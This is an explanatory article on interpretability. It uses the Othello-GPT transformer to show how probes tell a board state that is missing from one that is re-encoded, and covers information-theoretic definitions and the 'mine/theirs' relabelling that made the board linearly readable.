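# Re-encoded or missing: how to tell whether a network lacks part of a game board or stores it in another form

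## Boards, move sequences and probes

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what information a trained neural network holds while it computes, and in what form. Board games suit this work because the rules determine the exact position after any series of moves, so researchers can check a claim about what the network holds against a known answer. A conventional game program stores the position in a board array, a table with one entry per square. A network that has learned the game from lists of moves has no such table, so any information it holds about the position is in its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Researchers look for the board there with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one chosen fact from the activations.

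When a probe fails on part of the board, it can be hard to tell whether the network lacks that part or stores the same facts in a form the probe cannot read. This problem arose early with a small network for the game Othello, and most of what follows requires some familiarity with both the game and the network.

### Othello and its array

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, two of each colour, with matching colours diagonally opposite. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, each new disc must outflank the opponent, which means that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover must then flip all the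 outflanked discs. A player must pass if no move would flip a disc, and may not pass otherwise. Discs never leave their squares, but they can change colour many times. The game ends when neither player can move, and the colour with more discs wins.

In the Federation's sample game Black opens on C4 (column C, row 4) and flips the white disc on D4, which now stands between two black ones. White answers on C3 and flips D4 back along the diagonal. With 0 for an empty square, 1 for black and 2 for white, the position looks like this as a hand-written array:

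```
     A B C D E F G H
 1   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
 2   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
 3   0 0 2 0 0 0 0 0
 4   0 0 1 2 1 0 0 0
 5   0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0
 6   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
 7   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
 8   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

 player to move: 1
```

Real programs do much the same. ScummVM's *API documentation* lists the code for an Othello puzzle in an old computer game, where an 8×8 table holds 0 for empty, 1 for the player and 2 for the machine. Another hand-written program, *Source code for othello*, stores a grid together with the number of the player whose turn it is. The extra field is useful because a pass changes the turn without changing the grid. As long as nobody passes, the turn can be worked out from the number of discs on the board (an even number means Black).

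The same game can also be recorded as a list of moves, C4, C3, called the history. The history leaves out colours and flips, but it determines the whole array because anyone who knows the rules can replay the moves. It can leave out passes too, since a player must pass when they have no legal move and can't pass otherwise. The board doesn't determine the history, because different histories can lead to the same board.

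### A network that gets only the moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on move histories alone. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and like them it predicts the next item in a sequence from the items so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). A token names only the square, so the token for C4 is the same whether Black or White plays there. Nanda, who reports experiments on the same network in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, counts 61 tokens, including a special one for passing.

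(Anyone who goes back to the original paper should know that Li and colleagues start from the mirror image of the Federation's set-up and let the letters name rows. Their C4 is not a tournament player's C4.)

The training set held 20 million games, which a program generated by choosing among the legal moves at random. In the position above, Black has four legal moves, C2, D3, E6 and F5, and a random player picks each of them a quarter of the time. The best possible prediction therefore gives each of the four a probability of one quarter and every other square zero. Predicting well requires knowing which moves are legal, but not which are good. Li and colleagues also trained a second version on championship games, in which human experts played to win. They collected about 140,000 of these and used four fifths for training.

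Li and colleagues never gave the network a board, the rules, or even the fact that B4 and C4 are neighbours. After training on the random games, the network's first choice was illegal in 0.01% of cases on games it had not seen before, compared with 93.29% before training. For the version trained on championship games, the error rate was 5.17%. Memorising whole games does not explain the low rate, because it was still only 0.02% when they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained the network again.

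Somewhere between the list of moves and the list of legal replies, then, the network does something useful. Where to look for it depends on how a transformer is built. The first step turns each move into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers. The vector then goes through eight layers, and each layer adds its results to the vector instead of replacing it. This running total is the residual stream. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write a layer as two additions. In slightly adapted notation, with $x_t^l$ for the vector at move $t$ as it enters layer $l$:

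$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \text{Att}_l^h(x_{\le t}^l)$$

$$x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

The eight attention heads, $\text{Att}$, bring in information from the vectors of earlier moves but not later ones, which would reveal the move being predicted. The $\text{MLP}$, a small network inside the layer, then processes the vector at move $t$ without using the vectors of other moves. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into 60 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. When researchers ask whether Othello-GPT holds the board, they are mainly asking about the 512-number vectors after a given layer.

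It would not be surprising to find only part of the board there. A programmer would compute the array by updating it after every move, but Nanda points out that a transformer cannot do this, because it has a fixed number of sequential steps and must handle the positions after every move in parallel. It can still easily tell occupied squares from empty ones. A square stays occupied once it has been played, and Li and colleagues note that a simple weighted sum over the moves is enough to make the distinction. Colour is harder, because a single move can flip discs at the far end of a line, and a later move can flip them back.

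### Probes and interventions

The word "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer of a network, without altering the network. Li and colleagues applied the method to Othello-GPT. They ran partial games through the trained network, stored the activation vectors, and paired each vector with the true board, which an ordinary program can compute from the rules. They trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

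A linear probe uses only weighted sums. For the square D4, for example, it multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products to get one score each for black, white and empty, and picks the highest. The formula is $\text{softmax}(Wx)$, where $x$ is the list of 512 numbers and $W$ holds three weights for each. The full board needs 64 such probes. Alain and Bengio stress that a linear probe measures only how well flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer. They also note that the training problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false optimum. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training.

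A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer between the activations $x$ and the output. It computes $\text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, it could output "black" when exactly one of two internal sums is positive, a rule that no single weighted sum can express.

Neither kind of probe can establish that the network uses what the probe finds, since a fact may sit in the activations as a leftover from an earlier step. To test for use, researchers run interventions, in which they change the activations, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes as it should if the activations have the supposed meaning. In the position above, a researcher might shift the vector until the probe classifies D4 as black instead of white. If the later layers use that part of the vector, the network should predict the moves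 that are legal on the altered board. D3 should drop out, since it was legal only because it outflanked the white disc on D4. B2 and F6 should come in, since a black disc on D4 would let Black outflank C3 from B2 and E5 from F6. C2, E6 and F5 should stay. Li and colleagues made such changes through many small corrections to the vector, while Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction to it at every layer.

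The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an essay by Li for general readers, presents all this as a story. A crow sits outside a window, out of view of the board, and hears two friends call out their Othello moves. After many visits it starts to call moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. One day the owner of the house finds two kinds of birdseed on the sill, laid out in a grid that matches the last game. A friend rearranges some seeds as a prank, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to probing the network, and rearranging them corresponds to intervening on it.

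### When the probe scores badly

The owner in the story was lucky that the crow had laid its seeds out in a grid, with one kind of seed for each colour, because any player would recognise that as the board. A crow could also keep track of the same game using piles of seeds that no player would recognise as a board.

Li and colleagues used linear probes to label each square black, white or empty, and the error rate was at least 20% at all eight layers. Yet the network's own first choice of move is illegal only once in ten thousand cases. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, a low probe score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it.

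The first reading, that the network lacks part of the board, is less surprising than its near-perfect play suggests. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an essay for general readers, points out that Othello-GPT was not trained to predict boards. The network learns from moves, and only the probe learns from boards, so training does not reward the network for storing facts about the position that don't improve its predictions. Space is also limited. By Nanda's rough estimate, a full board takes up 128 of the 512 numbers, at two per square. If part of the board is missing, the network has learned to find legal moves without it, and someone should work out how.

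On the second reading, the low score results from the researcher's choice of labels and probe. A person would label the squares black, white and empty, and a weighted sum is a convenient probe, but training does not require the network to use those labels or to store the board in a form that a weighted sum can decode into them. Othello-GPT stores the colours as "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player to move. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. If researchers had stopped at the first linear probes, they could easily have concluded that the network had failed to learn the colours of the discs, which it does track.

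A stronger probe does not settle whether the network lacks part of the board or stores it in another form. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) grants that nonlinear probes can reveal information that a linear one misses, but warns that a probe with unlimited power may succeed by doing the computation itself. The move history determines the board, so if the activations hold only a compressed list of the moves, a strong enough probe could learn the rules of Othello, replay the game and output a perfect board that the network never computed.

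## What makes state re-encoded and what makes it missing

We can define the difference between a re-encoded board and a missing one without a probe, using only which histories produce different activations. Neither a weak probe nor a strong one settles whether a board is re-encoded or missing.

### Groups of histories

In Othello the histories C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 lead to the same board. A board array therefore sorts histories into groups, one group per board, and these two belong to the same group. The next two do not:

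- F5, D6, C3, D3, C4
- D3, C3, F5, D6, C4

The two histories fill the same squares, but the first leaves a black disc on C3 and a white one on D3, while the second leaves white on C3 and black on D3. A board array distinguishes these histories, but a record of only which squares are full would not.

Activations sort histories too. Two histories fall into the same group if the network computes exactly the same numbers for both. Write $b(h)$ for the board after history $h$ and $a(h)$ for the activations. State is re-encoded if histories with different boards always get different activations:

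$$b(h) \neq b(h') \;\Rightarrow\; a(h) \neq a(h') \quad \text{for all } h, h'$$

State is missing if the activations merge at least one such pair:

$$b(h) \neq b(h') \;\text{ and }\; a(h) = a(h') \quad \text{for some } h, h'$$

If the board state is re-encoded, each set of activations occurs with only one board, so a fixed rule can recover the board from the activations, even if that rule has to be an enormous look-up table. If the rule only has to copy the numbers out, the network has stored the board array as it stands rather than re-encoded it. If part of the state is missing, the same activations can occur with different boards, so no such rule can exist, because it would have to give two answers for the same input.

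Activations may also differ between histories in the same group. If the network computes different numbers for C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4, nothing is missing, since the rule can map both to the same board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a model's predictions generalise after further training. They say that the predictions "respect state" if they agree for inputs with the same state, and "distinguish state" if they typically differ for inputs with different states. Missing state is the counterpart, inside the network, of a failure to distinguish state. They also point out that comparing states in this way has the advantage of not depending on the labels. Calling the discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white changes what a probe has to learn, but it doesn't change which histories belong together, as long as the array includes the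 player to move.

The definition so far is all or nothing. Entropy gives it degrees. The entropy of the board, $H(B)$, is the average number of bits it takes to identify the board, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with even odds. The conditional entropy $H(B \mid A)$ is the average number of bits still open to someone who already has the activations:

$$H(B \mid A) = -\sum_a p(a) \sum_b p(b \mid a) \log_2 p(b \mid a)$$

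The conditional entropy $H(B \mid A)$ is zero if the board is re-encoded and positive if part of it is missing. The difference $I(B;A) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$ is the mutual information between board and activations, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe should estimate this quantity. Unlike the grouping definition, $H(B \mid A)$ depends on the distribution of games. Merging two common openings raises it more than merging two rare ones, and merging histories that never occur does not raise it at all.

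### Two discs

A board with only two discs, each black or white, is small enough to check by hand. There are four boards (BB, BW, WB and WW), all equally likely, so the board holds 2 bits. A coin toss that has nothing to do with the discs decides whose turn it is. Here are four things a network might store:

| Stored in the activations | Boards merged | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mine or theirs for each disc, plus the player to move | none | 0 |
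| Mine or theirs for each disc | BB with WW, BW with WB | 1 |
| Whether the two discs match | BB with WW, BW with WB | 1 |
| The colour of disc 1 | BB with BW, WB with WW | 1 |

The first code has a different form from the array but keeps all of its information. "Mine, theirs, White to move" can only mean that disc 1 is white and disc 2 is black. Without the player to move, "mine, mine" could mean two black discs on Black's turn or two white discs on White's turn. A network that doesn't store the player to move has therefore lost one bit, because it cannot distinguish a board from the same board with all colours swapped.

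The third code loses the same bit about the board as the second. The two differ only when the player to move is available elsewhere in the network, because adding it to the second code restores the whole board, while adding it to the third restores nothing. The fourth code also loses one bit, but a different one, since it separates BB from WW and merges BB with BW. Counting lost bits therefore doesn't fully describe what is missing, and it helps to list the boards that the activations merge. Whether a merger does any harm depends on the task, since a network that only has to report whether the discs match needs only the third code.

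The turn is independent of the board in this example, but in real Othello the number of full squares determines whose turn it is unless a player has passed. The second code, which marks each square as mine, theirs or empty, is therefore usually enough to work out the colours.

### Almost nothing is missing by this standard

Applying the definition to a real transformer causes a problem. The network deterministically turns each history into a long list of real numbers, so two histories will share a list only by an extraordinary coincidence. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Their theorem covers transformers that read a sequence from left to right, as Othello-GPT does, and whose components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If the initial weights are random and training consists of any finite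 number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one, any two different inputs produce different final vectors.

The proof takes two inputs and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic, this function is zero either for all weights or only on a set with zero volume. One choice of weights that separates the two inputs rules out the first case, and it is easy to construct, for example with an attention head that attends almost entirely to the first position where the inputs differ. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one. The last step shows that gradient descent cannot collapse a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

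Exceptions exist only if someone builds them on purpose, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided in any model or layer they checked. The closest pair in the first layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision, and the closest pair in its last layer was 0.62 apart. They then reconstructed prompts from the vectors at all positions in one layer of the small language model GPT-2. Their algorithm tried candidate tokens until the computed vector matched the observed one, and it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

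In Othello, the final vector determines the moves and the moves determine the board, so $H(B \mid A)$ is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude more generally that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". But the theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so $H(B \mid A)$ would also be zero for an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, whose moves are nearly all illegal. A value of zero therefore can't show what the trained network has learned.

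The reason lies in a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Applying a function to some data cannot add information about anything. For any function $c$,

$$I(B; c(A)) \le I(B; A)$$

Let $S$ be the history of moves. The activations $A$ are a function of the history, so $I(B;A) \le I(B;S)$. The moves determine the board $B$, so $I(B;S) = H(B)$. If no two histories produce the same activations, the history is also a function of the activations. Then $I(B;S) \le I(B;A)$ as well, so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about BERT, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. On the mild assumption that the vectors are all different, they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept the awkward result that searching for grammar in the vectors is then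 pointless, at least if one is looking only for information.

The same inequality means that a network's computation can never add information about the board. Even if eight layers track every flip of every disc, the final vector will hold no more information about the position than the list of moves does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but don't help anyone who can't decrypt them. Similarly, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that recovering the state with an arbitrarily complex function shows that the network did not destroy the information, but that this result largely reflects the input data.

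Counting histories as merged when their activations are very close might save the definition, but the researcher would have to choose the margin, and it would have to be large to matter. Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions when they reduced the precision of the weights to 4 or 8 bits. A margin does have some justification, because computers store numbers with limited precision and a difference of 0.001 may have no effect on the output. The reconstruction algorithm has a similar limit, since Nikolaou and colleagues guarantee success only for noise smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

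### Present, readable and used

Presence is therefore a weak condition, and people who say "the network has the board" usually mean something more. It helps to separate three claims. The board is *present* if the activations contain the information, as defined above. It is *readable* if a decoder from a stated class, such as all linear maps, can extract it. It is *used* if the network's output depends on it.

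In a similar philosophical account, *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the streets even if its owner can't use it to get around. Yetman's second condition is about what the system can use, whereas "readable" here is about what a researcher's decoder can recover, and a state can meet one condition without the other. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the activations of the language model Pythia-6.9B encode whether a subject is singular or plural before the model's output step expresses it. A probe learns from labels which direction to read, but the output step can only read along the difference between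 its two rows of weights for the competing answers, so the information stays unexpressed until the two directions align.

In the two-disc example, black is $+1$, white is $-1$, and $m$ is the player to move, written the same way. The first code in the table stores $m$, $r_1 = d_1 m$ and $r_2 = d_2 m$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the disc colours and an $r$ value of $+1$ means "mine". The colour of disc 1 is present, since $d_1 = r_1 m$, but because it is a product, no weighted sum of the three stored numbers has the right sign in more than three quarters of the cases. A linear probe trained in the usual way does worse, giving even odds for every position. A later layer could still compute the colour correctly every time by multiplying $r_1$ by $m$, and the network would then be using a colour that is present but not linearly readable.

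Suppose a second network stores $d_1$ and $d_2$ directly, and its task is to name the colour of disc 1. Its later layers multiply $d_2$ by zero. A linear probe can recover the colour of disc 2 perfectly, but changing that colour would not change the network's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the general case, in which the activations have two parts, one containing a model of the world, and the rest of the network uses only the other.

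Of the four combinations of presence and use, only use without presence is impossible. If two boards produce the same activations at some place in the network, everything the network computes from that place alone is also the same.

Trained networks also contain information they hardly use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a network must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Linear probes could partly predict the nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions they had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen attention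 link reduced it by about 1 point. These networks have only two layers and a task that depends on finding a single token, so the gap between what probes can decode and what the network uses may be smaller elsewhere. Further interventions suggested that attention uses the removed directions to compute where to attend, so "unused" here means only that the output did not need those directions at the place where Sharma and colleagues removed them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports the same pattern in sentence models, which can encode grammatical properties that their main task doesn't need.

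Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare such findings to block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures use by dividing the information the output carries about the right answer by the information the hidden state carries about it. By the data-processing inequality, this ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is a good summary of how much information reaches the output, but it is less informative about any particular place in the network. If a network stores the colour of disc 1 twice and reads only one copy, the ratio can be 1 even though the other copy has no effect on the output.

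### Proving presence and proving absence

It is much easier to prove that a network's activations contain information about the board than to prove that they don't. If a decoder, however complicated, predicts the board from the activations better than chance on held-out games, the activations contain some information about the board. Proving that the information is absent would require showing that no possible decoder could do this.

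The mathematics has the same lopsided form. Let $H_q(B \mid A)$ be a probe's cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which the true board surprises it. Pimentel and colleagues show that

$$I(B;A) \ge H(B) - H_q(B \mid A)$$

A probe therefore gives only a lower bound on the information. For the colour of disc 1 in the first code, the linear probe assigns equal probability to both colours, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the bound is zero, even though the code contains the full 1 bit about the colour.

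Large probes can also miss information that a network holds. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information about parts of speech BERT holds in eleven languages, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors must hold at least as much, because one can recover the word from them and look up its fastText vector. Yet the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, although each estimate came from the best of 50 trained probes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. Anyone who took the estimates at face value would have concluded that BERT lacked information it provably has.

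A researcher who claims that something is missing has to limit the claim, for example to "no linear probe recovers the colours of C3 and D3 from the residual stream after layer 4, on random legal games". Changing the decoder class, the place in the network or the distribution of games can reverse the result, so these limits are part of the finding. This is in line with the first principle in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), that every inference about a mechanism depends on how one measures it.

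Whether state counts as re-encoded or missing depends most obviously on the decoder class, which *Conditional probing* (2021) defines as a set of functions that each turn activations into probabilities for the labels. With the first code of the two-disc example, the set of linear functions fails, but any set that includes the product $r_1 m$ succeeds. Usable information is a measure that makes this dependence explicit by including the decoder class in its definition.

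Whether state is missing depends on where in the network one looks, because information moves around. Before the first layer of a transformer, the vector at each move depends only on the square just played and its number in the sequence. The two five-move histories from the beginning of this section both end with C4 on move five, so their last vectors are identical, and the colours of C3 and D3 are missing from those vectors in the strictest sense. The network as a whole still has the information, because the vectors of the earlier moves differ, and attention in the first layer brings that difference into the last vector.

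Whether a code loses information depends on the distribution of positions. In the two-disc example, if Black always moves next, "mine" always means black, so the second code loses nothing and a linear probe reads both colours without error. If the turn varies, the same code loses one bit, although the network has not changed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for this with the term "local world model", meaning one that holds for only some states of the world. Information can also be missing from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that no predictor working from activations can beat the best possible predictor working from the full input. If a researcher cuts off the first ten moves of each game, the remaining moves may no longer determine the board, in which case every decoder will fail on some positions even if the network has lost nothing.

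## Othello-GPT's colours: a gap that was a change of labels

For about five months, the published account of Othello-GPT was that it stored the board in a form no linear probe could read. The experiments were sound, and later studies largely reproduced the numbers. But the account changed in the spring of 2023 because someone tried different labels for the discs.

### A board that only nonlinear probes could read

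With black, white and empty as labels, the linear probes of Li and colleagues got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer of the network trained on random games. Their nonlinear probes got 11.3% wrong after the first layer, 1.7% after the seventh and 4.6% after the eighth. Li and colleagues repeated the training 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations stayed below a tenth of a percentage point, so the gap was not due to chance. The gap was smaller for the network trained on championship games, where the linear probes got about 24% of squares wrong and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% wrong.

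Li and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of the network to check whether the nonlinear probes were replaying the games themselves. If they were, they should have succeeded on the untrained copy too, but neither kind of probe did. The linear probes got 27% to 29% of squares wrong and the nonlinear ones 25% to 26%. The nonlinear probes' hidden layer therefore reduced the error rate very little on the untrained network, compared with about 20 percentage points on the trained one.

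Training had therefore put information about the board into the activations, and Li and colleagues concluded that the board's representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". When they used the nonlinear probes to guide edits to the activations, the predicted moves changed as expected, so it seemed reasonable to think that the rest of the network used a nonlinear code too.

Whether this was right affected how researchers could study the network. The residual stream is a running total, so, as Nanda and colleagues explain, researchers can split any linear reading of it into the contribution of each attention head or MLP and trace where a fact about the board comes from. A nonlinear reading doesn't split up this way.

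### The same activations with new labels

According to Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, the new labels came out of work on single neurons. Nanda had noticed neurons that seemed to respond to opposite colours after every move. One of them responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. These are the same pattern if the discs are labelled relative to the player to move instead of by colour, with an opponent's disc on the first square and the player's own disc on the second.

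Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to label each square mine, theirs or empty. They used the network that Li and colleagues had released, so the activations were the same as before and only the probes' target labels changed. The table gives the percentage of squares each method labelled correctly. The rows go from the network's input to near its output.

| Vector | Linear probe, untrained network | Most likely state, no activations | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty |
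|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 37.0 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 35.1 | 61.8 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 33.9 | 61.8 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 35.5 | 61.8 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 34.8 | 61.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 34.7 | 61.8 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| $x^6$ | 34.4 | 61.8 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 34.5 | 61.8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The 61.8% baseline comes from guessing each square's most common state at that point in a game, based on 60,000 training games. The linear probe reaches at most 75.0% accuracy with the labels "black" and "white", but 99.6% with "mine" and "theirs", slightly more than the nonlinear probe's best.

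The first row exaggerates the advantage of the mine/theirs probe. In the paper's notation, $x^0$ is the vector before the first layer. It depends only on the latest move and its place in the sequence, which isn't enough information to get 90.9% of the board right. The two probes with black/white labels barely beat the 61.8% baseline, so their scores do seem to come from before the first layer, but the mine/theirs scores seem to come from one layer later. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got almost the same sequence of mine/theirs scores, starting with 90.8% after the first layer. If we shift the mine/theirs column by one layer, that probe still beats the nonlinear one at every layer that can be compared, but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

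The 35% in the untrained network's column is also odd, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues got 71% to 73% from the linear probes on their own untrained network, so the 35% probably reflects a badly fitted probe. Their result is the fairer baseline, and it makes the 75% for black and white look even less impressive.

Hazineh and colleagues found the same contrast as Nanda and colleagues, with scores between 74.9% and 75.8% for black and white and up to 99.5% for mine and theirs. They also trained smaller networks, including one with a single layer and a single attention head that still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read mine and theirs in all of these networks, and did about as well on the first layer of a one-layer network as on the first layer of an eight-layer one. A network therefore does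 not need several layers to encode colours as mine and theirs. However, editing the internal board of the one-layer networks did not steer their moves, so they did not use the code that the probes could read.

The code may appear so early because ownership is easier to compute than colour. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every second move, some to the moves of the player whose turn it is and some to the opponent's. Nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers of Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network do this. Because the players alternate and the opponent made the latest move, a head can separate the two players' moves by counting backwards, without any record of which player is Black.

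### Why the linear probe had to fail

The letters from the two-disc example are enough to explain the failure. The colour $d$ of a disc is the product of its ownership $r$ and the player to move $m$:

| To move, $m$ | Ownership, $r$ | Colour, $d = rm$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black, $+1$ | mine, $+1$ | black, $+1$ |
| Black, $+1$ | theirs, $-1$ | white, $-1$ |
| White, $-1$ | mine, $+1$ | white, $-1$ |
| White, $-1$ | theirs, $-1$ | black, $+1$ |

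Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or: the disc is white when exactly one of $r$ and $m$ is negative. Suppose the network stores $r$ and $m$, and a linear probe computes the score $w_r r + w_m m + b$ and answers "black" if it is positive. The two rows with a black disc require

$$w_r + w_m + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -w_r - w_m + b > 0,$$

and adding these gives $b > 0$. The two rows with a white disc require

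$$-w_r + w_m + b < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_r - w_m + b < 0,$$

and adding these gives $b < 0$. No weights can satisfy all four conditions.

A probe could still get three of the four rows right, but ordinary training doesn't lead there, because neither stored number is any guide to the colour on its own. Since $r^2 = m^2 = 1$, the averages over many positions are

$$E[d\,r] = E[m], \qquad E[d\,m] = E[r].$$

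Both are zero if each player is to move half the time and a disc is as often mine as theirs. If black and white discs are also equally common, the training loss is flat where all the weights are zero. Because the loss is convex, this point is its minimum, so the trained probe gives both numbers zero weight and assigns every disc even odds of being black or white.

This argument assumes that the activations contain no separate record of $d$. If Othello-GPT had also stored the absolute colours along their own directions, the linear probe would have found them. The probe's failure therefore rules out a good linear record of black and white, but the network could still store the colours in another form.

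A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units per square to get the colour right:

$$rm = 1 - \text{ReLU}(r - m) - \text{ReLU}(m - r)$$

The result is $1$ if $r$ and $m$ agree, since both ReLU terms are zero, and $-1$ if they differ, since one of the terms is $2$. The probes of Li and colleagues could therefore read black and white almost perfectly from a network that stored ownership and turn linearly, because the nonlinear step could happen entirely inside the probe.

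The same reasoning gives a rough prediction of the linear probe's score. The estimate is a back-of-the-envelope one and comes from none of the papers. After $n$ moves the board holds $4 + n$ discs, which over moves 1 to 59 averages 34 discs, or 53.1% of the 64 squares. (Li and colleagues give 52.95% as the error of always guessing "empty", which agrees. A footnote in their paper has 47% for the same error, but that must be the accuracy.) A probe that recognises every empty square and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc would score

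$$46.9\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 53.1\% \approx 73.4\%.$$

The observed 75% is barely higher. Nearly all of it comes from telling full squares from empty ones.

The last percentage point or two may come from whose turn it is. The opponent has just placed a disc and flipped at least one, so the player to move tends to have fewer discs on the board. A move that flips $f$ discs changes the difference in disc counts by $1 + 2f$, and averaged over both players' turns, the player to move is behind by half that. If moves flip two discs on average, which is a guess, the player to move is behind by 2.5 discs when there are 34 on the board, and the opponent owns 53.7% of them. A linear probe that can read the turn could then score 75.4% by labelling every disc white on Black's turns and black on White's turns, without reading any disc's colour.

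The linear probes of Li and colleagues scored up to 79.6%, somewhat better than this, and the estimate doesn't explain why. They still fell just short of the 80% that Garg gets from knowing who placed each disc and ignoring every flip.

### One player's turns at a time

If the alternating turns prevent a linear probe from reading the colours, the probe should be able to read them when the turn is held fixed. On Black's turns $m = 1$, so $d = r$ and "black" means "mine". On White's turns $d = -r$, and "black" means "theirs". A linear probe trained only on Black's turns can therefore learn the original labels, black, white and empty. A probe trained only on White's turns can learn them too, with the opposite weights for the colours. In a probe trained on both, the two sets of weights cancel out.

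Baldwin reports that Nanda first demonstrated the linear code by training probes on alternate moves only. The probe trained on Black's turns also worked on White's turns after Nanda swapped its two colours, though it made more mistakes in the corners.

This check is easy to run when a linear probe has failed, since it needs no new network or stronger decoder. If the probe had still scored badly on Black's turns alone, the check would have ruled out the turn as the reason for the gap, and the colours would have been missing or mixed up with some other variable.

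The split probes are partly open to the objection that the researcher supplies the turn, because selecting only Black's turns gives the decoder the value of $m$. The objection does not apply to a mine/theirs probe trained on all positions. The researcher uses the turn to determine the correct answers, but the probe receives only the activations and has to classify every disc as mine or theirs in games it was not trained on.

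Converting "mine" and "theirs" back to black and white requires knowing whose turn it is. Baldwin trained a new network on 5 million random games and found that a linear probe could identify whose turn it was from the activations with over 99% accuracy. On the same network, the mine/theirs probes exceeded 97% accuracy in each of the last four layers. Both factors are in the activations, and multiplying them is a fixed rule that recovers the colours, so the colours are re-encoded rather than missing.

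### When a player passes

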